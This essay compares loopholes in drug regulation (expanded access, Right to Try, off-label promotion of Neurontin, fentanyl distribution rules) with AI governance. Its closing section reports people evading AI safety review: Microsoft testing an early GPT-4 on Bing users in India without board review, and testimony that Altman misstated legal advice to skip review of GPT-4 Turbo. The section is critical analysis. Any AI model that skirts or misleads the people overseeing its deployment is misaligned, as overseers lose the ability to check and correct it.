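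The AIDS epidemic made the harm of waiting for drug approval hard to ignore. Patients were dying within a few years of diagnosis, and many were willing to take risks that a healthy person would refuse. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opens with an AIDS patient who complains of having too little control over what they can do to get well. In 1987 the FDA expanded the "treatment IND", which lets companies supply promising drugs to seriously ill patients while trials continue. A later "parallel track" provided drugs to people who couldn't join a trial.

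In 1965 a doctor in Israel reported that thalidomide relieved a painful complication of leprosy. American patients later got it through a government compassionate-use program, before the FDA approved it for leprosy in 1998. Under the approval, the manufacturer had to register every prescriber and patient, and women had to take monthly pregnancy tests. The drug was still as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1961, but the company and the FDA now knew who was taking it.

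The argument from personal choice is very persuasive when a dying, well-informed adult will bear nearly all of the risk. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone who did not choose it, such as the children whose mothers took thalidomide. Access before approval can also hurt future patients if so many people take a drug outside trials that nobody finds out whether it works.

### Expanded access

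Expanded access is the supply of an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients outside a clinical trial, with the FDA's permission. Its present form dates mainly from rules issued in 2009. The eCFR lists three conditions that every request must meet:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative.
- The possible benefit justifies the risk.
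- Supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval.

Suppose a woman with a rare cancer has run out of approved treatments and lives too far from the nearest trial to join it. Her doctor first asks the manufacturer of an unapproved drug to supply it, which the manufacturer can refuse to do for any reason. If it agrees, the doctor applies to the FDA, explaining why other treatments are unsuitable and setting out the dose and how to monitor her. An ethics committee must review the plan, and she must give informed consent. In an emergency, the FDA can give permission by telephone, and the doctor then has 15 working days to send the paperwork.

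Because the doctor applied, he or she has the reporting duties that a company has in a trial, and must send safety reports to the FDA. If the company had applied, the doctor would report adverse events to the company, which would send the safety reports. The FDA generally allows only one course of treatment for a single patient and receives a written summary of the results at the end.

Limits on what companies can charge make expanded access a poor substitute for a launch. A company needs the FDA's written permission to charge at all. It can then recover the direct cost of making and shipping the drug, plus some administrative costs for larger programs, but it can't charge for research or add a profit. An independent accountant must approve the calculation. The ban on promotion also applies. Merrell's distribution made commercial sense because it prepared the market for a product, and these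 limits remove much of that incentive.

The exemption's requirements also get stricter as more patients receive the drug. If many doctors request the same drug for the same use, the FDA may ask the company to combine the requests into one program for an "intermediate-size" group. The company then needs enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about that many patients, and at least early signs that the drug could work. For widespread use, the company must be actively seeking approval, and for a serious disease it will normally need data from large late-stage trials. The FDA can accept less evidence if the disease is immediately life-threatening. This graduated design differs from the single threshold that regulators often set for starting a full review.

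### What a 99% approval rate means

The FDA allows nearly every expanded-access request it receives. A ten-year review by Jarow and colleagues, summarized in slides published by the National Academies, found that 99.3% of 8,922 new applications to the agency's drug center went ahead. The center put 24 single-patient requests on hold, later lifting ten of the holds, and denied 38 emergency requests, usually because there was no emergency. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. FDAnews' *FDA Approved Over 99 Percent of Expanded Access Requests in 2016* reports that the agency allowed 1,741 of 1,757 requests in fiscal 2016.

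Permission is also quick. The median review time for 1,332 cancer requests from 2012 to 2014 was two days, or less than 24 hours in an emergency, according to the same National Academies slides.

The FDA's review may be useful even though the agency approves 99% of requests. Doctors who know the requirements probably don't file hopeless requests. The FDA can also improve a request without refusing it. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, told Congress in 2017 that it recommended changes, for example to the dose, in about one case in ten.

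Its center for biological products, such as vaccines and cell therapies, has been less permissive. FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive* reports that in fiscal 2018 the center received a large number of single-patient requests for one product and found the risk unreasonable or the information insufficient. Excluding those requests, it still allowed only 91% of non-emergency requests for single patients. FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports* show that the center allowed 173 of 192 non-emergency single-patient applications and all 136 emergency ones.

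The high rate also leaves out patients who never reached the FDA. Critics quoted in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* say barriers keep vast numbers of patients from applying. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA has said that most refusals come from manufacturers, often because of short supply or safety worries. Supporters of looser rules reply that companies refuse because they fear a death outside a trial could hurt the drug's chances of approval. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the FDA is rarely the main obstacle.

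Patients who get access often receive a drug that is later approved. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* examined 398 programs in a public register and found that the FDA had approved 76% of the 210 drugs they supplied. RAPS describes a study of individual requests in which the share was much lower. Of the 408 drugs that patients requested between 2010 and 2014, the FDA had approved 30% by September 2015, though some were still in trials. Registered programs also tend to open late, when a company already expects approval. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (Puthumana, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examined 92 approved drugs and found that their programs opened a median of 10 months before the drug reached the market.

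Ten months is a long time for someone with a year to live. But the programs add little to public knowledge, since only 2% of the 398 had posted results in the register. The FDA receives safety reports that the public doesn't see, but other doctors and patients still learn far less than they would from a trial.

### The Right to Try Act

By March 2017 more than 30 states had passed "right to try" laws, which aimed to let terminally ill patients take experimental drugs without asking the FDA. Congress passed a federal Right to Try Act in May 2018, creating a second route to these drugs alongside expanded access.

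| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Serious or life-threatening disease, no satisfactory alternative | Life-threatening disease, approved treatments exhausted, unable to join a trial |
| Drug | Evidence required depends on the disease and the number of patients | Has completed a Phase 1 trial and is still in active development |
| Manufacturer's agreement | Required | Required |
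| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
| Ethics committee | Required | Not required |
| Reports to the FDA | Safety reports and results | Annual summary |
| Promotion and profit | Barred | Barred |

Phase 1 trials usually involve only 20 to 80 people and test mainly for side effects. They can show that a drug is highly toxic, but they provide little evidence of whether it works and can easily miss a rare or delayed harm. Thalidomide had few obvious effects on most adults and might well have passed a Phase 1 trial.

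Supporters, led by the libertarian Goldwater Institute, argued that a dying patient should not need a government agency's consent to try an unapproved drug. They also wanted to remove companies' reasons for refusing, so the Act protects manufacturers and doctors from most lawsuits. It also restricts the FDA from using bad outcomes against a drug's application, unless they are critical to judging its safety. The FDA's main argument against the earlier bills was that it already allowed 99% of requests for unapproved drugs. Opponents added that the Act would remove the patient's best independent check without requiring any company to supply a drug.

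Patients have used the new route very little. The FDA's published totals show only a small number of drugs supplied under the Act, while well over a thousand requests a year still go through expanded access. This is fairly good evidence that the need for FDA permission was not what kept most patients from getting drugs. The low use also means that opponents' fears of widespread harm have not come true, although problems would be hard to detect with so few patients and only annual summaries.

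Some states have since gone much further. In 2022, Arizona passed a law on treatments designed for a single patient's genes, since such treatments can't go through ordinary trials. In 2023, Montana dropped its requirement that patients have a life-threatening illness. In 2025, it created a license for clinics offering drugs that have completed only Phase 1 trials, and required those clinics to spend 2% of their profits on access for Montana residents.

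The Montana law removes two of the limits that keep expanded access small by letting healthy people qualify and letting clinics make money. But its reach is uncertain because federal law still prohibits companies from shipping an unapproved drug between states without an exemption. A manufacturer that supplies a Montana clinic could therefore face action from the FDA.

### Convalescent plasma in 2020

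Expanded access can also grow too large while still meeting its formal conditions. Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains antibodies, and in early 2020 doctors hoped it would help patients with COVID-19. In April the FDA allowed the Mayo Clinic to run a national expanded-access program with federal funding, and by the end of August doctors had treated more than 90,000 patients through the program.

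The program had no control group of similar patients who did not receive plasma. Patients could get plasma for certain through the program, or join a trial and have a 50% chance of getting a placebo or ordinary care. Most people would choose the program, and several American trials struggled to recruit. The FDA's rules prohibited expanded access from interfering with trials, but the program had no cap on enrollment to enforce this.

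The Mayo researchers had to compare patients who received plasma with different levels of antibodies. About 9% of those who got high levels died within a week, compared with about 14% of those who got low levels. Other differences between the patients could have explained the gap, and even if the antibodies caused all of it, they saved about 5 patients in 100. When the FDA authorized emergency use in August, Commissioner Stephen Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100. He had confused a 35% relative reduction with an absolute one, and he apologized.

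The British RECOVERY trial gave a much clearer answer. It randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to receive plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days. A similar trial that enrolled about one in eight of the Americans in the Mayo program would have been roughly as large as RECOVERY and might have finished months earlier.

The program reached hospitals that could not have run a trial, and it quickly showed that serious side effects from plasma were uncommon. Later research left open the possibility that plasma helps people with weak immune systems. But most of the 90,000 patients probably got no benefit, and their treatment did little to settle whether other patients should receive plasma. A more useful design would have offered plasma mainly through randomized trials wherever hospitals could run them and kept expanded access for everyone else.

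### Compounded weight-loss drugs

A small exemption can grow even faster when it is profitable. Compounding pharmacies mix drugs to order, for example for a patient who is allergic to an ingredient in the standard product, and don't need FDA approval for them. The law generally bars them from copying approved drugs but relaxes this rule during a shortage. In 2022 semaglutide and tirzepatide, the GLP-1 drugs sold as Wegovy and Zepbound for weight loss, went into shortage, and online clinics were soon advertising cheaper compounded versions across the country. By February 2025 the FDA had declared both shortages over, and it gave pharmacies a few months to stop. Many switched to "personalized" versions with unusual doses or added vitamins, and argued that these were not copies. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy and so competes with the compounders, estimated in 2025 that about a million Americans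 were still using compounded GLP-1 drugs. In February 2026 the FDA said it would restrict the supply of active ingredients to companies that mass-marketed them. Many patients had gained a treatment they could not otherwise find or afford. But the shortage exemption had no limit on profit or on the number of patients, so by the time it expired, an industry had grown up around it and had a financial incentive to look for another exemption.

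## How approved drugs are used and promoted off-label

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may legally prescribe it for other purposes, at other doses or to other patient groups. This off-label use makes up roughly a fifth to a quarter of American prescribing and, unlike expanded access to unapproved drugs, needs no permission from the agency. A drug company can therefore win approval for a small market and earn most of its money in a much larger one. Parke-Davis did this in the 1990s with the epilepsy drug Neurontin, and it broke the law by promoting the unapproved uses.

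### Why a narrow approval can open a wide market

American law restricts the uses a company may promote a drug for, but once the drug is on sale, a doctor may prescribe it to any patient for any purpose. To get a drug approved, the company must name its intended uses in the application and show, usually with two randomized trials, that the drug works for them. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* notes that the Supreme Court has called doctors' freedom to prescribe off-label an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's mission, because the agency's job is to regulate drugs without directly interfering in medical practice.

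The law bans off-label promotion indirectly, by requiring a drug's label to give adequate directions for every use the company intends. A company that promotes an epilepsy drug for migraine shows that it intends the drug to be used for migraine. If the label has no directions for that use, the drug counts as "misbranded", and selling it is a crime.

Suppose a company has a drug that might help with both a form of epilepsy and chronic pain. Pain trials would be expensive and might fail. If the company applies for approval for epilepsy alone, it needs only the epilepsy trials, but doctors can also prescribe the drug for pain, so the company can profit from both uses. An AI safety committee would leave a similar gap if it approved a model for one purpose and customers could use it for any other.

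A company that seeks approval for a narrow use to sell a drug widely is practicing regulatory arbitrage, but it breaks the rules outright if it promotes the unapproved uses. The two usually go together, because a narrow approval is worth much more if someone tells doctors about the other uses.

### How common and how risky off-label use is

In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley and colleagues (2006) compared the diagnoses for which American doctors prescribed 160 common drugs in 2001 with the drugs' approved uses. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that off-label use, or about 15% of all use, had little or no scientific support. Gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, had the highest off-label share, at 83%.

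Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, studied 1.6 million prescriptions from a household survey covering 2016 to 2021. They found that 25% were off-label, counting a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. When they considered only the condition linked to each prescription, the off-label share rose above 40%. Patients reported their own conditions, so an on-label prescription could look off-label if the patient forgot to mention an illness.

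The best evidence of harm comes from Quebec, where doctors using one electronic record system recorded why they prescribed each drug and what happened afterwards. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) covered 46,021 of their patients and more than 150,000 new prescriptions. Its results imply about 24 adverse events a year for every 1,000 people taking a drug off-label, compared with about 15 for every 1,000 taking one for an approved use. After adjustment for other differences, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

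The strength of the evidence for a use predicted the extra risk better than its approval status did. The extra risk came mainly from uses without strong scientific evidence, where the rate was 54% higher than for approved uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

These studies can't fully separate the drug's effect from the patient's condition. Doctors often try an unproven use after the standard treatment has failed, so their off-label patients may already be sicker. The same problem affects Blankart and Lichtenberg's finding that people with more off-label prescriptions were in worse health. The Quebec study also counted harms but not benefits, and a patient may reasonably accept more side effects from a drug that works.

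### Children and cancer patients

Some off-label prescribing is good medicine. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* explains that drug trials have historically excluded children and pregnant women because of safety concerns, so labels often have no instructions for them. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites a large study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription.

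Many off-label prescriptions stay close to the drug's approved use. *Off-label drug use in children and adolescents treated with antidepressants and antipsychotics* followed 700 patients aged 4 to 18 in three German-speaking countries and found that about 67% of treatment episodes were off-label. In half of the off-label antidepressant episodes, the only reason was the patient's age, meaning the drug was approved for the child's illness but only in older patients.

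Estimates of the share of cancer therapies that are off-label range from 50% to 75%. A drug approved for one tumor may work on another with similar biology, and a patient with a rare cancer may die before anyone completes a trial. A ban on off-label prescribing would take these treatments away along with the unsupported ones. It would also slow the discovery of new uses, which doctors sometimes find before companies do.

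### The promotion of Neurontin

The FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993 for adults with partial seizures, only alongside another drug and at no more than 1,800 milligrams a day. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, expected it to earn $500 million in profit over the life of its patent. In 1995 it began planning to market the drug for conditions not on the label, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *In re Neurontin* (2013).

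Warner-Lambert had a commercial reason not to seek approval for Neurontin for uses outside epilepsy. The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004) explains that Neurontin's patent was due to expire soon and that the company was developing a successor, the "son of Neurontin", for epilepsy and other conditions. If the FDA approved Neurontin for those other conditions, cheap generic copies could compete with the successor and reduce its sales.

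A former employee's lawsuit made many of Parke-Davis's internal documents public. *Narrative review* (Steinman, Bero and colleagues, 2006) used them to reconstruct the Neurontin campaign and found that much of it took the form of medical education and research. Health Care Renewal's *The Stealth Marketing of Neurontin* (2006) quotes the study at length. Parke-Davis paid medical education firms $13,375 to $18,000 for each journal article they arranged, including a $1,000 fee for the author. When two nearly identical trials of Neurontin as the only treatment for seizures gave conflicting results, the marketing team decided not to publish the negative one.

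The company also ran a study called STEPS, in which more than 700 doctors enrolled an average of three patients each and received $300 per patient. The doctors raised the dose until seizures stopped or the patient reached 3,600 milligrams a day, twice the approved maximum. The study had no control group. The published report described it as a test of effectiveness, but its goal in company documents was to "teach physicians to titrate Neurontin to clinical effect", or adjust the dose until the drug works. The company measured success partly by market share. Merrell had used the same method with thalidomide more than 30 years earlier.

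Warner-Lambert also paid doctors as "consultants" to attend presentations on off-label uses of Neurontin. The events included trips to Hawaii and the 1996 Olympics, and the doctors did little or no consulting. At one supposedly independent event where a speaker planned to criticize Neurontin, the company planted people in the audience to ask favorable questions. It also promoted the drug for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better.

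Neurontin's sales rose from $93 million in 1995 to nearly $3 billion in 2004, and off-label uses accounted for most of the increase, according to UCSF (2009). Some patients benefited. In 2002 the FDA approved the drug for nerve pain after shingles, and the trial court found evidence that it helped with some other kinds of nerve pain. But the court found no reliable evidence that it worked for bipolar disorder or migraine, or at high doses.

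UCSF's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006) discloses that most of the documents came from the whistleblower's side of the case and that three of the four researchers had been his unpaid expert witnesses. Their account could be one-sided, but a guilty plea and a jury verdict support its main points. Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to two felonies in 2004, admitting off-label promotion but not fraud. In 2010, a jury in a suit by the health insurer Kaiser found fraud as well.

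### Methods of off-label promotion

*Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analyzed 41 whistleblower complaints against drug companies in 18 cases that the Department of Justice had joined. The complaints alleged that companies wanted doctors to use a drug for a different disease (85% of complaints), for a variation of the approved condition or in a different group of patients (54%), or at a different dose or schedule (34%). Many companies allegedly had more than one of these aims.

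| Whom the company tried to influence | Share of complaints | An alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | Gifts and fees for doctors who prescribed the drug off-label |
| Its own staff | 90% | Sales quotas that staff could meet only through off-label sales |
| Insurers and other payers | 56% | Telling doctors to prescribe a rival's drug as well, which the patient could ignore, because the insurer required patients to try it first |
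| Patients | 44% | Searching records in doctors' offices for people who might take the drug |

Of the 37 complaints that described internal practices, 25 mentioned efforts to hide off-label promotion. Company lawyers warned against off-label marketing, but staff understood the warnings as a show, and managers then gave different orders orally. One company labeled its off-label material "do not detail", meaning "do not show this to doctors", but made the labels easy to remove.

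The percentages describe allegations that no court had tested in a full trial. Nine of the cases produced more than one complaint, so the behavior of a few companies may be counted several times. The sample also leaves out any company that hid its conduct well enough to avoid a lawsuit.

### When a fine deters

A company that treats lawbreaking as a business decision will compare the profit with the expected penalty. A fine deters it only if:

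**chance of detection × penalty > profit from the violation**

For example, if the profit is $100 million and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must exceed $400 million.

The $430 million that Warner-Lambert agreed to pay in 2004 consisted of a $240 million criminal fine and $190 million in civil payments. It was equal to about nine weeks of American Neurontin sales, according to The Pink Sheet's *Neurontin Settlement Of $430 Mil. Is High For Off-Label Case* (2004). The profit from illegal promotion is harder to establish, but a rough estimate is possible:

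| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales, 1995 to 2004 | Steady growth from $93 million to $3 billion a year | About $9 billion |
| Off-label sales | 80% of the total | $7.2 billion |
| Sales caused by illegal promotion | One-third of off-label sales | $2.4 billion |
| Profit on those sales | Half of revenue | $1.2 billion |

On these assumptions, the settlement equaled only about a third of the profit, so it would not have deterred the company even if detection had been certain. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty was about $108 million, and a fine would have had to exceed $4.8 billion to deter it.

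The least certain assumption is the share of sales that illegal promotion caused. In Kaiser's lawsuit, the economist Meredith Rosenthal compared promotional spending with prescriptions across the country. She estimated that fraudulent marketing caused 99.4% of the prescriptions that psychiatrists wrote for bipolar disorder, 70% of those for nerve pain and 27.9% of those that neurologists wrote for migraine. Pfizer's expert changed some of her assumptions and found no significant relationship, but the court accepted her figures. The conclusion holds even if promotion caused far fewer sales than she estimated. $430 million exceeds the profit only if promotion caused less than about 12% of off-label sales when detection is certain, or less than 3% when the chance of detection is one in four.

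In 2013 the appeals court upheld a $142 million award to Kaiser against Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000. The next year Pfizer agreed to pay $325 million to other insurers and health plans, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer adds another $325M to Neurontin settlement tally*. That settlement brought the total for off-label claims to nearly $900 million, which is still less than the estimated profit, and it came long after most of the sales.

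The formula leaves out legal costs, damage to reputation and the risk of prison. It also treats the company as one decision-maker, although the managers who planned the campaign may have left by the time the company pays the penalty. The criminal charges against Warner-Lambert covered conduct before Pfizer took it over, so Pfizer's shareholders bore much of the cost. Prosecuting individual executives would address this, but Kesselheim and colleagues noted in 2011 that such prosecutions were rare.

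### Whistleblower suits

The Neurontin case began with David Franklin, who worked for Parke-Davis for about five months in 1996. He sued under the False Claims Act, a law against submitting false bills to the government, because public health programs had paid for prescriptions that resulted from the illegal promotion. A private citizen can file such a suit in secret, and the Department of Justice then investigates and may take over the case. The whistleblower receives part of any money recovered, which in Franklin's case was $24.64 million.

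Whistleblowers are valuable because much illegal promotion happens in private conversations between sales staff and doctors. Kesselheim and colleagues counted 55 whistleblowers, 71% of whom were sales representatives. The 16 cases that had settled produced $7.9 billion.

Outsiders who have a reason to complain can also help expose off-label promotion. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* studied 74 British cases from 2003 to 2012 that an industry body had decided. Rival companies started 57% of them and health professionals 22%. Only one came from the body's own active monitoring, and none came from a complaint by the government's medicines regulator.

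But whistleblower suits are slow. Franklin's complaint stayed secret for more than three years, and the case took nearly eight years to settle. Neurontin's sales grew throughout. When Pfizer settled in 2004, it agreed to train and supervise its sales staff. Five years later it paid $2.3 billion to settle claims over other drugs, including Lyrica, the successor to Neurontin.

A settlement may not change prescribing either. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) examined olanzapine, an antipsychotic whose maker, Eli Lilly, had paid the federal government $1.4 billion. The study found no fall in off-label prescribing after the settlements, whether or not a state had investigated the company. Doctors had been using the drug for years by then, and a fine on the company gave them no new reason to stop.

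### Limits on sales visits

Hospitals can limit visits from drug sales staff without waiting for a lawsuit. Ian Larkin and colleagues tested the effect of such limits in a 2014 study of 31 academic medical centers, which The Incidental Economist describes. They examined antidepressant and antipsychotic prescriptions by pediatricians and child psychiatrists between 2006 and 2009. They compared the change at centers that restricted visits with the change elsewhere over the same period, to avoid mistaking a general trend in prescribing for an effect of the policy.

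After the restrictions, doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for drugs that sales staff usually promoted, for both approved and off-label uses, and more for drugs that sales staff did not promote. Mad in America quotes the researchers' conclusion that "detailing", the industry's term for sales visits, "influences physician prescribing more than FDA approval does". A follow-up study in 2017 found modest changes that were statistically significant in six of eight drug classes, according to Psychiatric News (2017).

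This evidence is stronger than the evidence for whistleblower suits because it compares prescribing with and without the countermeasure. But the restrictions also reduced prescribing for approved uses, and the change in prescribing does not show whether patients did better. Centers that chose to restrict visits may also have been trying to improve prescribing in other ways.

Kaiser's experience with Neurontin supports the same conclusion. By the spring of 2002, its doctors' group in Northern California had barred Pfizer's representatives from promoting the drug to its members and had started a campaign for appropriate use, which other regions joined. The number of Kaiser patients starting Neurontin fell by about a third while national use kept rising. Kaiser did not forbid any prescription, and it paid even for drugs not on its recommended list. The case can't show how much of the fall came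 from the promotion ban and how much from the campaign.

### Restricted distribution

The FDA limits who may prescribe, dispense or receive some dangerous drugs. The best-known example is the registration and pregnancy-testing program for thalidomide, which left doctors free to prescribe the drug off-label. Most patients took it for cancer, especially multiple myeloma, for years before the FDA approved it for myeloma in 2006.

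The FDA had less success with fast-acting fentanyl, an opioid that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The agency approved these products for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already took strong opioids around the clock. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body is not used to opioids. In 2008, Cephalon agreed to pay $425 million to settle claims that it had promoted three drugs off-label, including its fentanyl lozenge, Actiq. From 2012, a joint program for fast-acting fentanyl products required doctors, pharmacies and outpatients to enroll, and doctors had to pass a test on the risks.

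Jeffrey Rollman and colleagues obtained the program's monitoring reports through a freedom of information request and published their findings in 2019. Insurance claims indicated that about 35% to 55% of patients who received the drugs were not used to opioids. Claims data can miss opioids that patients paid for themselves, but that is unlikely to explain such high figures. Enrollment also didn't stop the drug company Insys from bribing doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray. A jury convicted the company's founder, John Kapoor, of racketeering conspiracy in 2019, and a judge sentenced him to five and a half years in prison.

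The program tested whether doctors knew the rule but did not require them to document, for each prescription, that the patient met it. The FDA added that requirement for outpatients in December 2020 and told pharmacies to verify the record before dispensing. The thalidomide program had always checked the patient's condition as well as the doctor's training, which probably explains much of the difference.

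### The Caronia ruling and the 2025 guidance

Most of these countermeasures assume the government can punish off-label promotion. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York weakened that power in *United States v. Caronia*. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Orphan Medical, which made the narcolepsy drug Xyrem. The government recorded him promoting it to a doctor for unapproved uses, including fibromyalgia, and a jury convicted him.

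The appeals court overturned Caronia's conviction by two votes to one. It held that the government could not prosecute drug companies and their representatives simply for speech promoting the lawful, off-label use of an approved drug. The majority reasoned that because doctors may legally prescribe off-label, keeping truthful information from them could lead to worse decisions. The government argued that it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use. The majority disagreed because prosecutors had told the jury that the promotion itself was the crime. The dissenting judge, Debra Ann Livingston, warned that this reasoning threatened the system of drug approval, because a company that can promote a drug for any use once it has approval for one has little reason to test the others.

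The ruling is binding only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it does not protect false or misleading claims, so much of the Neurontin campaign would still be illegal. But it partly reverses the burden of proof. The approval system requires a company to show that a drug works for a particular use before promoting it for that use, whereas a prosecutor who relies on the promotion alone may have to show, under *Caronia*, that the company's claims were false or misleading. That is difficult when nobody has run good trials.

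The FDA has since relaxed its policy. In January 2025 it published final guidance on how companies may send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses without waiting for a request. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* quotes the FDA as saying that it does not intend to treat a communication that follows the recommendations "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use". The FDA also does not expect companies to submit the material when they first share it. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses (SIUU)* (2025) notes that the final version allows more than the 2023 draft, partly because it drops a limit on companies' own presentations. The guidance was not yet in effect when the FDA published it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical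 Products* (2025).

There is a good case for this change in fields such as cancer care, where doctors already rely on off-label treatments and need to know about new trials. But the company decides which studies to send. Parke-Davis planned to publish its favorable Neurontin trials and withhold the others, so a doctor could have read accurate reports of every published trial and still been misled about the drug.

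## Cases at AI developers that resemble these routes

AI developers have had several disputes over whether a model got the review or safeguards it should have. The best evidence that somebody tried to avoid a review concerns GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but it rests mainly on one witness. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India looks more like a failure to follow the rule. Two disputes over OpenAI's risk ratings in 2026 exposed gaps in the company's wording. The best-known releases to selected users had sound safety reasons.

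### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its products, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) told the British government before an AI safety summit that the two companies had agreed on levels of capability at which the board had to review a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means using the model in another product, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

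Before GPT-4 came out, Microsoft tried an early version on Bing users in India without the board's review. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about this in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch report, says she didn't consider the model a huge risk but thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

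In 2024 Microsoft told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. But it later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

OpenAI's directors also learned of the test by accident. According to a *New Yorker* investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), an employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. TechCrunch lists the test among the warning signs that led the board to briefly fire him in 2023.

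The test resembles booking swaps through a foreign affiliate in that it took place abroad and through another company. But banks moved their trades because different rules applied abroad, whereas the joint board's rule covered Microsoft's products and made no exception for India. Unless the early version fell below the agreed capability levels, Microsoft broke the rule rather than finding a way around it.

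Thalidomide is a closer parallel, because in both cases a company gave the public an unreviewed product as a test and the people responsible for oversight found out late. But the regulator kept refusing Merrell's drug, and Merrell used the samples to prepare the market. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft expected the board to object. Software companies routinely try new features on a small share of users, and the Bing team may not have considered the test a deployment. Microsoft's test is evidence of poor compliance and reporting, but not of intent to avoid review.

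### Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified about it in a video deposition that the court saw on May 6, 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati testified that this was false.

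Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). The *New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati sent the model to the board anyway, according to Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a brief secondhand summary. If so, the attempt to skip the review failed.

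Altman testified six days after the court saw Murati's deposition. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he rejected Musk's accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", and said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. That defense does not address what he told Murati, and the trial's outcome could not settle that question either, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business.

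Murati has reasons to criticize Altman. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports her testimony that Altman had "undermined" her. But she was under oath, and similar complaints date from before the lawsuit. In fall 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote memos alleging that Altman had deceived colleagues about internal safety protocols, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the *New Yorker* article. The memos are only partly independent evidence, because Sutskever later testified that many of his screenshots came from Murati.

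The case resembles Lehman's use of an English legal opinion to get its auditors to accept its repos, in that someone relied on a lawyer's view to show that a control did not apply. Lehman did have a legal opinion, though, and the problem was how the bank used it. According to Murati, OpenAI's lawyers had never given the view that Altman attributed to them, which she learned by asking one of them.

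The legal question was reasonable because the board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a company can't repeat a full review for every small update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) later covered updates if the model's abilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. With this written rule, the chief executive no longer has to interpret the requirement informally, although OpenAI's leadership can still reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

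If Murati's account is accurate, this is the only one of these cases with direct evidence that a senior executive tried to avoid a review. But her account is one person's recollection of private conversations, and Altman may have misunderstood Kwon.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first launch at the High level for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI was not sure the model belonged at that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. It therefore applied the rating as a precaution.

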